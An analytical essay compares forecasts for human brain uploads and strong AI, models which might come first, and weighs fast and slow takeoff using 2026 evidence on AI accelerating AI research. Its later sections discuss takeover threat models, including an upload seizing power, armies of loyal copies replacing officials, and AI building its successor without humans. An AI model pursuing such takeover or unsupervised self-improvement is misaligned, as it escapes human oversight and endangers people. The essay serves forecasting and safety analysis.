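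The wager changes again when all of humanity uploads. If eight billion people each face a 20% chance that surgery will go wrong, and their results are independent, about 1.6 billion die and the rest survive. But if uploads can't be conscious, every upload fails, so a 20% chance that they can't be is a 20% chance that everyone dies. One old or sick person might reasonably accept that risk, but it could still be reckless for all of humanity to take it together.

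Even if uploading turned out to be fatal, humanity could survive if some people kept their biological brains. A few million would be enough to continue the species, provided they had land, legal protection and some way to defend themselves against uploads and AI. They would need to secure these before most people uploaded, because they would have much less power to demand them afterwards.

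## The dates assumed for uploads and for strong AI

How much pressure people face when deciding whether to upload will depend on whether strong AI arrives before uploading. Forecasters have been predicting dates for both for almost forty years. Their dates for copying a human brain range from 2019 to several centuries from now, partly because they disagree about the brain and partly because they have often been predicting different events.

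### Forecasts for human emulation

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave dates only for the hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching a brain takes about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for uploading. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expected tiny robots to copy the contents of a living person's brain in the early 2040s. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* reports a third date from him, 2045. It also reports a reply from the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller, who thought uploading could take centuries and that nobody had a realistic estimate of when a brain-sized connectome would arrive.

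Henry Markram, who ran a Swiss attempt to simulate a rodent's brain called the Blue Brain Project, was the most confident. He told a TED audience in 2009 that scientists could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes only that emulations arrive within the next century or so.

Two forecasts are based on detailed models. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gave a median date of 2064, by which half of the model's successful runs had produced an emulation. Schons, in Asimov Press (2026), put the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He called this optimistic and said it could easily be 20 to 50 years too early.

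McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive somebody preserved by 2025. The researchers didn't ask when this might happen, and told respondents to imagine that technology had advanced as far as it needed to and that the preserved bodies had lasted until then. Everyone who answered a question about one prerequisite thought it at least 50% likely that by 2040 researchers would show that a chemical method can preserve the connections throughout a human brain. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, people who work in this field are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists.

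| Forecaster | Year made | Date given | What the date is for, and its basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 (supercomputer), 2030 (personal computer) | computing power to match a brain, from price trends |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | end of the 2030s | uploading, from trends in computing and scanning |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 2019 to 2111 | the year $1 million buys enough computing, for different levels of detail |
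| Markram | 2009 | 2019 | a human brain in a computer, from his own research plan |
| Sandberg | 2014 | median 2064 | emulation, if it ever arrives, from a model with random inputs |
| Miller | 2015 | perhaps centuries | uploading, from a neuroscientist's view of the brain's complexity |
| Hanson | 2016 | within about a century | an economy of emulations, from his judgement |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | early 2040s | copying a living brain, from technology trends |
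| McKenzie and colleagues | 2025 | none; 62% that it ever works | reviving people already preserved, from a survey |
| Schons | 2026 | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | a generic human emulation, from costs and expert interviews |

Some scepticism about uploading doesn't depend on dates. Schneider thinks an upload wouldn't be you, whether it was made in 2045 or 2500.

Schons's date of the late 2040s is for emulations that fall short of uploads. He expects the first ones to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any particular person's memories or personality. He describes copying an individual as a further and more speculative step. The takeover and safety arguments rely on choosing whom to copy, so even if Schons is right, the relevant date for them is later.

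### How one assumption moves the date

The older forecasts mostly extrapolate the price of computing. If an emulation needs *C* operations per second, a dollar now buys *P* of them, the project has a budget of *B* dollars, and computing per dollar doubles every *d* years, then the number of years until the project can afford the computer is

t = d · log₂(C / (P · B))

If *d* is two years, a tenfold error in *C* or a tenfold change in the budget moves the date by 6.6 years. An error of that size would be tolerable, but *C* is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

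In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, the date when $1 million would buy enough computing power for an emulation depends on how much detail the emulation needs. If simplified neurons that only fire or stay silent were enough, it would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which they expected to be available at that price by 2019. Modelling each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail would take 10²² operations per second and move the date to 2033. Tracking the cell's chemistry as well would move it to 2044. Following single molecules would take 10⁴³ operations per second and move it to 2111.

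Neuroscientists can't yet say which of these is right. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through its connections and their strengths. But the respondents had no clear consensus on which physical features or what scale of detail is critical.

Sandberg's 2014 model treats the uncertain quantities as random. Each run works like this:

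1. Draw a level of detail, most often one with detailed electrical models of neurons, and convert it into a computing requirement.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit a curve to a random sample of past computing prices and find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Pick a year in the next thirty for serious work on scanning whole brains to begin. Add a delay of around ten years for scanning, and a much less certain delay for learning to turn scans into working models.
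5. Take whichever arrives last (the hardware, the scanning or the neuroscience) as the date of the first emulation.

Sandberg ran this model 100,000 times. Hardware arrived last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. He then tried different data and a different curve for the price of computing, and kept the other assumptions the same.

| Computing trend | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs in which hardware never gets good enough |
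|---|---|---|---|
| levels off (main data) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| levels off (older data) | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none, given enough time |

The medians in this table leave out the runs that fail, so they don't show when half of all runs have produced an emulation. With the older data, the median date is five years earlier, yet fewer than half of all runs ever produce one. In the main version, half of all runs have succeeded by a date between 2064 and 2080, when 62.5% of the runs that eventually succeed have done so.

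In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected to the levelling off in an earlier version of the model, which had a median of 2059. He found it very implausible that the cost of computing would soon stop falling forever, especially at a level far above the cost of a biological brain, or that the money available for such a project would never grow. His objection seems right, but when Sandberg removed the ceiling, the median moved 51 years later, because a steady exponential fitted to the whole historical record grows more slowly than computing has grown since 2000. The date depends much more on the rate of progress over the next few decades than on whether computing eventually reaches a ceiling.

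A project that could spend $50 billion on computers instead of $1 billion could afford the necessary hardware about 11 years sooner, assuming computing power per dollar doubles every two years. The larger budget would bring the date forward only in runs where hardware was the last requirement to be met.

The model also has no separate date for building a body and surroundings for the emulation. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists these as one of four essential technologies, and the neuroscientist Rahnev (2025), in *Uploading the human mind to a computer*, treats accurate simulation of all the senses as a major obstacle. An emulation must wait for the last technology it needs, so adding a requirement can delay it but not bring it forward. Sandberg says people should treat his predictions with great caution because they largely combine his own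 guesses.

### Dates from the cost of a map

Schons's estimate depends more on the cost of laboratory work than on computers. Mapping costs fell from about $16,500 per neuron in 1986 to $100 in 2024, halving about every five years. For rodents, Asimov Press estimates that checking the tracing alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

A budget of $26 billion for mapping a human brain allows about 30 cents per neuron. If the cost starts at $1,000 per neuron and halves about every five years, it would reach 30 cents in about 2086. However, Google's PATHFINDER is supposed to cut human checking by a factor of about 80, which is equivalent to more than thirty years of the old trend. If the whole saving carried over to human brains, the date would be about 2054. This is a crude extrapolation from very few points, and it covers only the map, not the behaviour of the neurons. It does make Schons's estimate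 of the late 2040s look like a reasonable optimistic guess, but that guess relies heavily on new software working as well on a whole human brain as on small samples.

His forecast of a human emulation in the 2040s also depends on inferring what neurons do from scans instead of recording their activity in living brains. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls such inference speculative, but says that recording a whole mouse brain, neuron by neuron, may not happen until late this century, if ever. If the inference doesn't work, cheaper scans won't make a human emulation possible in the 2040s.

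### Forecasts that have already failed

Markram's ten-year deadline passed in 2019. The Blue Brain Project had begun in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without producing a working copy of a human or mouse brain. Blue Brain published models of parts of a rat's brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, roughly 2% of the number in a rat and 0.005% of the number in a person. Schons credits the effort with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

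The roadmap's earliest hardware date was also too early. According to the roadmap, $1 million should have bought a computer capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second seven years ago. Reaching that speed now takes about 15,000 H100s, which $1 million would rent for about a day and a half. The roadmap's dates imply that computing per dollar would double roughly every year, faster than it actually did.

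Moravec's hardware forecast came true early. Home graphics cards passed 10 trillion operations per second in about 2017, thirteen years before he expected a cheap personal computer to reach that speed. But nobody has a brain model to run on them that thinks like a person. This is stronger evidence against forecasting emulation from hardware than a missed hardware date would have been, because it shows that having the hardware was not enough.

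Schons argues that the failures of the 2000s are a poor guide to the present because Blue Brain started before there was even a computational model of a worm, while researchers now have wiring maps of whole insect brains and much richer data. This is a fair point, but Markram also had a plan, a budget and impressive technology. A better reason to take Schons more seriously is that people can check his forecast long before the 2040s. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years, so between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s. The Allen Institute gives the same range for the fly and the fish, but this isn't independent support, because one of its scientists co-wrote the report that Schons led.

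An earlier checkpoint is a US National Institutes of Health programme that, according to Asimov Press, aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. If the programme falls far behind, or if there is still no convincing fly upload in 2034, uploading a person by the late 2040s will not be feasible unless AI changes how the work is done.

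### Forecasts for strong AI

Most forecasts for strong AI are earlier than those for emulation, but their definitions vary at least as much. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, which leaves little overlap with Schons's dates.

In July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus showed forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The 2028 question requires one system to pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder 2032 question requires the system, among other things, to get through a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

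*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a far more demanding standard, AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's panel of experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

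The AI Futures Project bases its AI forecasts partly on the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The best model tested in March 2026 could complete tasks of about 16 hours. Reaching tasks of a 2,000-hour working year would take seven more doublings, or about two and a half years at that rate, which gives a date of late 2028. METR, which makes the measurements, considers them unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, so nearly all of this extrapolation lies beyond the range where anyone can check it.

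The laboratories' own dates are for AI that does AI research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. An automated AI researcher need not be strong AI, since it might be unable to do other work, such as running a hospital, but it could help people build strong AI soon afterwards. Both companies have a commercial interest in seeming close to the goal.

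Someone who says AGI is two years away may agree with someone who says it is twenty-four years away about nearly everything that will happen in between.

### Which would come first

Suppose that uploads have a constant chance *h* of arriving each year, strong AI has a constant chance *k*, and neither affects the other. The probability that neither has arrived after *t* years is about *e*^(−(*h*+*k*)*t*). Multiplying this by *h* and adding up over all future years gives the probability that uploads come first:

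h / (h + k)

With invented chances of 1% a year for uploads and 10% for AI, it is one in eleven, or 9%.

This is too generous to uploads, because it gives them a 1% chance of arriving next year, when nobody has emulated a fly. A better version supposes that uploads can't arrive for the first *D* years and have a chance of *h* a year after that. AI must also fail to arrive during those years, so the probability becomes

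e^(−kD) · h / (h + k)

Let *D* be 20 years and *h* be 5%, both invented figures. If AI has an even chance of arriving within six years, as the later Metaculus date suggests, *k* is about 11.6% and the probability that uploads come first is 3%. If AI has an even chance of arriving within 24 years, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, *k* is about 2.9% and the probability is 36%. Averaging the two results, which gives the AI forecasts equal weight, yields 19%. Nearly all of that comes from the slower forecast, so in these examples uploads come first mainly when AI is slow to arrive.

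All of this assumes that progress in one field has no effect on the other, which is false. Emulation researchers already use AI to trace neurons. If AI tools brought the earliest possible upload forward from 20 years to 10, the 3% in the Metaculus case would rise to about 10%. But AI developers use AI tools too, and if the tools doubled the speed of both fields, the probability would still be 3%. It rises only if the tools speed up emulation more than they speed up AI. Schons's doubts about how far AI can speed up laboratory work suggest that they won't, particularly if gains at individual steps don't multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

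Work on uploads could also affect when strong AI arrives. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations would help AI developers. If so, some of the effort that raises *h* also raises *k*, and people who race to get uploads first could make that outcome less likely.

A war that destroyed chip factories would slow both AI and emulation. An effective halt to AI development could greatly lower *k* without affecting most neuroscience. If it cut *k* to 0.5% a year, uploads would have an 82% chance of coming first under the same invented numbers. That assumes the halt lasts for decades and emulation researchers still have the chips and AI tools they need.

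### From strong AI to the first upload

The assumption that uploads and strong AI arrive independently fails most obviously after strong AI arrives. If uploads had a constant 1% chance of arriving each year, they would take another century on average, regardless of progress in AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that uploads would follow strong AI after roughly a year or more. Its summary allows for several years, and even in its very optimistic case the wait is about six months.

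That estimate depends on running tens of thousands of microscopes at once. By the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in the memo's two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. No microscope yet combines the required speed and resolution. The memo's author thinks such microscopes would be simple enough to mass-produce, and that the main difficulty would be getting the parts.

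The author also doubts that a superintelligence could find a way to avoid slicing the brain. It would have to extract petabytes of information about one person from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. No existing method of imaging a living brain comes close to this. The author presents this doubt as a judgement about physics and admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives.

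Schons's doubts about AI bear on this estimate too. Suppose a project would take *T* years without AI, a share *p* of that is physical work that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. The project then takes

T · (p + (1 − p)/s)

If *T* is 22 years and *p* is 60% (an invented figure), even an infinitely fast AI would only cut the time to 13 years. The memo gets to one year by assuming that money and robots allow most of the physical work to be done in parallel. This is plausible for scanning, since technicians can cut a brain into more than a million small blocks and image them separately. It is much less plausible for testing whether an emulation stays like the original. Researchers have to compare a mouse emulation with a living mouse, which takes a year to have a year's experience however fast the emulation runs. The memo's two to four months of mouse tests could therefore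 detect that an emulation can't walk or learn a maze, but would probably miss a slow change in its character.

The memo also measures time from the arrival of AGI and assumes that superintelligent AI then removes every obstacle that isn't physical. If superintelligence came ten years after AGI, human-level AI would have to design the experiments and work out the update rules in the meantime, and the first upload could come many years later than the memo suggests.

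## Fast onset compared with slower routes to advanced AI

Superintelligence could follow human-level AI after ten years, as in that last example, or after a few weeks. People who expect a short gap usually think that a machine able to design machines could start a chain of ever better designs, or that enough chips could already exist to run thousands of copies of the first machine mind as soon as it arrives. Either could happen with uploads as well as de novo AI.

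### Machines that design better machines

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers built his 2010 article on the singularity around this chain of designs.

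An intelligence explosion would follow only if machines improve faster than the work of improving them gets harder. Chalmers made this assumption explicit in his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist the argument. A machine twice as capable as its designers could still get stuck if the next improvement were ten times as hard to find as the last.

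Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned the assumption into something that people could measure. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that *A* doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. With a fixed number of researchers and chips, suppose that efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = k · A^ε

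where *k* is a constant. The exponent ε, which economists call an elasticity, is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when *A* rises by 1%. Better AI that helps with research pushes ε up, and the exhaustion of easy ideas pushes it down. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1−ε) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 20 years when ε is 0.8, ten years when it is exactly 1, and less than six years when it is 1.2. At 1.2, the formula reaches infinity before the end of the eighth year. No real machine could do that, and Cunningham and colleagues expect ε to change along the way. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is only that ε is above 1 at the time.

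In industries from farming to semiconductors, the value has been well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI would have to do the additional research itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the philosophers who defend an intelligence explosion haven't given enough support for the growth they assume.

Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure ten times as efficient would make the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and cutting its computing use to zero would only double the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress could also stall for lack of data, chips for experiments, or human judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

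*Can intelligence explode* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes speed from intelligence, which is useful when thinking about uploads. An upload running on faster chips can do ten years of thinking in one year, but it still has only the thoughts the original person could have had.

### Many copies at once

A hardware overhang could produce a sudden change without any such feedback. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg started from a claim by Moravec and others that cheap computing power on the scale of a human brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades, and considered what would happen if software were the harder problem. Sandberg explained in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that an AI limited by hardware would start with few copies, whereas if software were the limit, chips would keep improving while developers waited for an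 idea. He concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

For an emulation, the missing idea might be the update rules, or the missing piece might be a good enough scan. How sudden the change is then depends on how many chips each copy needs. Suppose a project completes the last neuron model while it controls 1% of the world's 2026 chips, or about 400,000. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total doubles every seven months. If the project keeps its 1% share and each copy needs *c* chips, the number of months until it can run a million copies is

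7 · log₂(1,000,000 · c / 400,000)

| Chips per emulation | Copies on the first day | Time until a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 9 years |
| 2,000 | 200 | 7 years |
| 200 | 2,000 | 5 years |
| 15 | 27,000 | 3 years |
| 1 | 400,000 | 9 months |

Governments would have most of a decade to respond if running each upload took 20,000 chips, which is the estimate for a detailed upload. If one chip were enough, the project would be running as many uploads as a city has people before anyone outside knew that it had succeeded.

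Better software would also shorten the wait by reducing *c*, since each halving of *c* saves seven months. Estimates of how much AI developers reduce the computing power they need range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If emulation software improved threefold a year, the nine-year wait in the top row would shrink to less than five years.

Running many copies of a researcher doesn't guarantee fast research. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could match 1,000 people working for ten, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. On the first day, 400,000 copies of one neuroscientist could read every paper in the field, but they would still have to wait for laboratory results.

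Sandberg's reasoning applies better to uploads than to today's AI. Developers need far more chips to train a model than to run one copy of it. If a developer used 400,000 chips for training, and each copy needed 8 to 16 chips, as the 2026 memo on emulation assumes, the same chips could run 25,000 to 50,000 copies the day after training ended. So many copies of a trained AI can appear at once even if hardware was the last obstacle. An upload is made from a scan, without a training run, so a project that has barely enough hardware to run its first upload has none to spare for a second.

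Contrary to the worry about partial emulations, Sandberg also thought it would be relatively good if brain research gave AI developers the insight they lacked, because AI would then arrive while hardware was still scarce. If the number of chips doubles every seven months, AI that arrived a year sooner would start with less than a third as many, enough to run, for example, 10,000 copies instead of 33,000. But people would also have a year less to make it safe, and losing that year seems worse than starting with more copies.

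### Slower routes

Trained AI could instead keep improving in public for many years. Companies would release each model, customers would find its faults, and people would keep checking the work that mattered. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from getting organisations to change how they operate, which is slower still. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work to suit the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, with people still in control.

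Their argument is convincing for hospitals, courts and power stations, but much less so for AI laboratories, which can use a new model the day they finish training it, without outside permission. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while most of the economy hardly changes. In that case, slow adoption elsewhere would be poor evidence that AI itself was improving slowly, and could badly mislead people outside the laboratories.

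Biological enhancement would be slower because each generation has to grow up. If parents could choose embryos likely to become more intelligent adults, those children would need about 25 years to become researchers. They might then find a better method, but four rounds of improvement would take a century. The slow pace would leave plenty of time to notice mistakes, which is part of the appeal to people who want smarter humans to solve alignment. It also means that enhanced people could help only if advanced AI took a very long time to develop or governments stopped it.

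People could also join their brains to machines gradually, through implants. Each new implant would need surgery and trials on patients, and the biological part of the brain would limit the person's overall speed. If that part still did half the work of a task, an infinitely fast implant would only double the person's speed. Nobody could copy such a person onto spare chips either, so a hardware overhang wouldn't matter. Both limits would disappear if the artificial part eventually did nearly everything and could run without the brain, because the person would then be an upload.

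### Evidence from 2026

Until the autumn, the evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development was mixed. The tasks that AI could complete were rapidly getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, though it said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

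In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback between better AI and faster AI research was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports, they estimated that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents was about 9%, and found that it had been rising. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

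METR published newer evidence on 5 November, from an investigation of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, they judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

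METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still directed the research and that most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier with an older model.

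Twelve times the productivity and twice the progress are less inconsistent than they look. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each supplied half the growth, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
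2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips hasn't sped up, researchers have to work about nine times as fast to make discoveries three times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps ten times the original speed.

The same steps show how much extra research effort each further doubling of progress would need.

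80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection to the twofold figure. One of the newer models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

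METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains from seeming close to a breakthrough. However, METR took no payment, and Anthropic had claimed less than a twofold acceleration in August. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

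Anthropic's August position now looks out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, roughly a doubling of progress due to AI. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. According to Cotra, the company wrote in its share filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and 80,000 Hours reports that the company said in a later filing that it had met it.

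AI has probably sped up AI research at one leading company by a factor of 1.4 to 2. This doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. If a company's rate of progress doubles and then stays constant, there has been no intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

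The employees' reports suggest that the threshold might be close. If their productivity really doubled between the two models, the gain would exceed 15% per point as long as the models were less than five points apart on the index. But people's informal estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence, and Cunningham's threshold is also uncertain. A better test will be whether progress is faster in 2027 than in 2026 without faster growth in the number of researchers and chips.

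### What people could do with more time

METR's investigation took eleven weeks. Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, so during that time it made progress that would once have taken about five months. 80,000 Hours imagines the speed-up growing until two years of progress at the old pace takes six weeks. During another eleven-week investigation, the company would then advance by the equivalent of nearly four years beyond the models the investigators first examined. Their report might be accurate but of little use to anyone deciding whether to release the latest model.

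A slow takeoff would also make it harder for one group to get far ahead. A project with a six-month lead would be 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if ability, on some measure, doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. Sandberg thought that a sudden breakthrough would reward whoever moved first and tempt developers to compromise on safety. Most societies would also be unprepared for it, particularly if years of disappointment had persuaded them to stop worrying.

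If nobody else was about to overtake them, developers would also be more likely to wait long enough for slow changes in an upload's character to show.

But a slower onset also gives more groups time to acquire the technology, including careless or hostile ones. Two countries that each expect the other to have a million uploads in nine years may spend those years preparing for war. Competition doesn't necessarily keep progress slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

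People can also become dependent on AI gradually. A hospital that has relied on AI for ten years may no longer employ anybody who could run it without AI. Gradual disempowerment happens through many such changes, each of which seems reasonable at the time. People would notice a sudden takeover, though perhaps too late to stop it, but during a slow loss of control there might never be a point when enough of them agreed that something had gone wrong.

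### Which upload arguments need a fast takeoff

Bostrom's scenario, in which a single upload takes over, requires a fast onset. If the upload took ten years to become much more intelligent, other people would have time to make their own uploads unless its makers could stop them. Shulman's scenario of loyal copies requires a hardware overhang but not an intelligence explosion. A government with 20 copies on the first day would have to spend years building up its army of uploads in view of its rivals, whereas one with 400,000 could replace its officials and much of its police force before other governments had decided what to do.

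The argument that emulation research brings dangerous AI sooner applies whether takeoff is fast or slow. The concern is more serious in a fast takeoff, because people would have to do nearly all their safety work before strong AI arrived and could not easily make up lost time. In a slow takeoff, they could continue the work afterwards with help from human-level AI.

Using uploads as a safety plan requires uploading to develop quickly and AI to develop slowly. A hardware overhang would help if it provided 400,000 careful uploaded researchers on the first day. But the same chips could run de novo AI, so someone would also have to control how other people use their hardware.

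Uploads would displace workers whether copies took two years or forty to become cheap. In a slow transition, people could buy shares, change the tax laws and decide who may vote while they still had some bargaining power. They could also fail to act, because each year's loss would be small.

Humanity may be more likely to upload itself and not survive if AI and uploading develop slowly. Surgeons would have more time to fix the faults they can observe, but the extra time wouldn't reveal whether uploads feel anything, and more and more people would upload in the meantime. In a fast takeoff, frightened people might accept a badly tested procedure, but many others would probably still have biological brains when the first failures became obvious.
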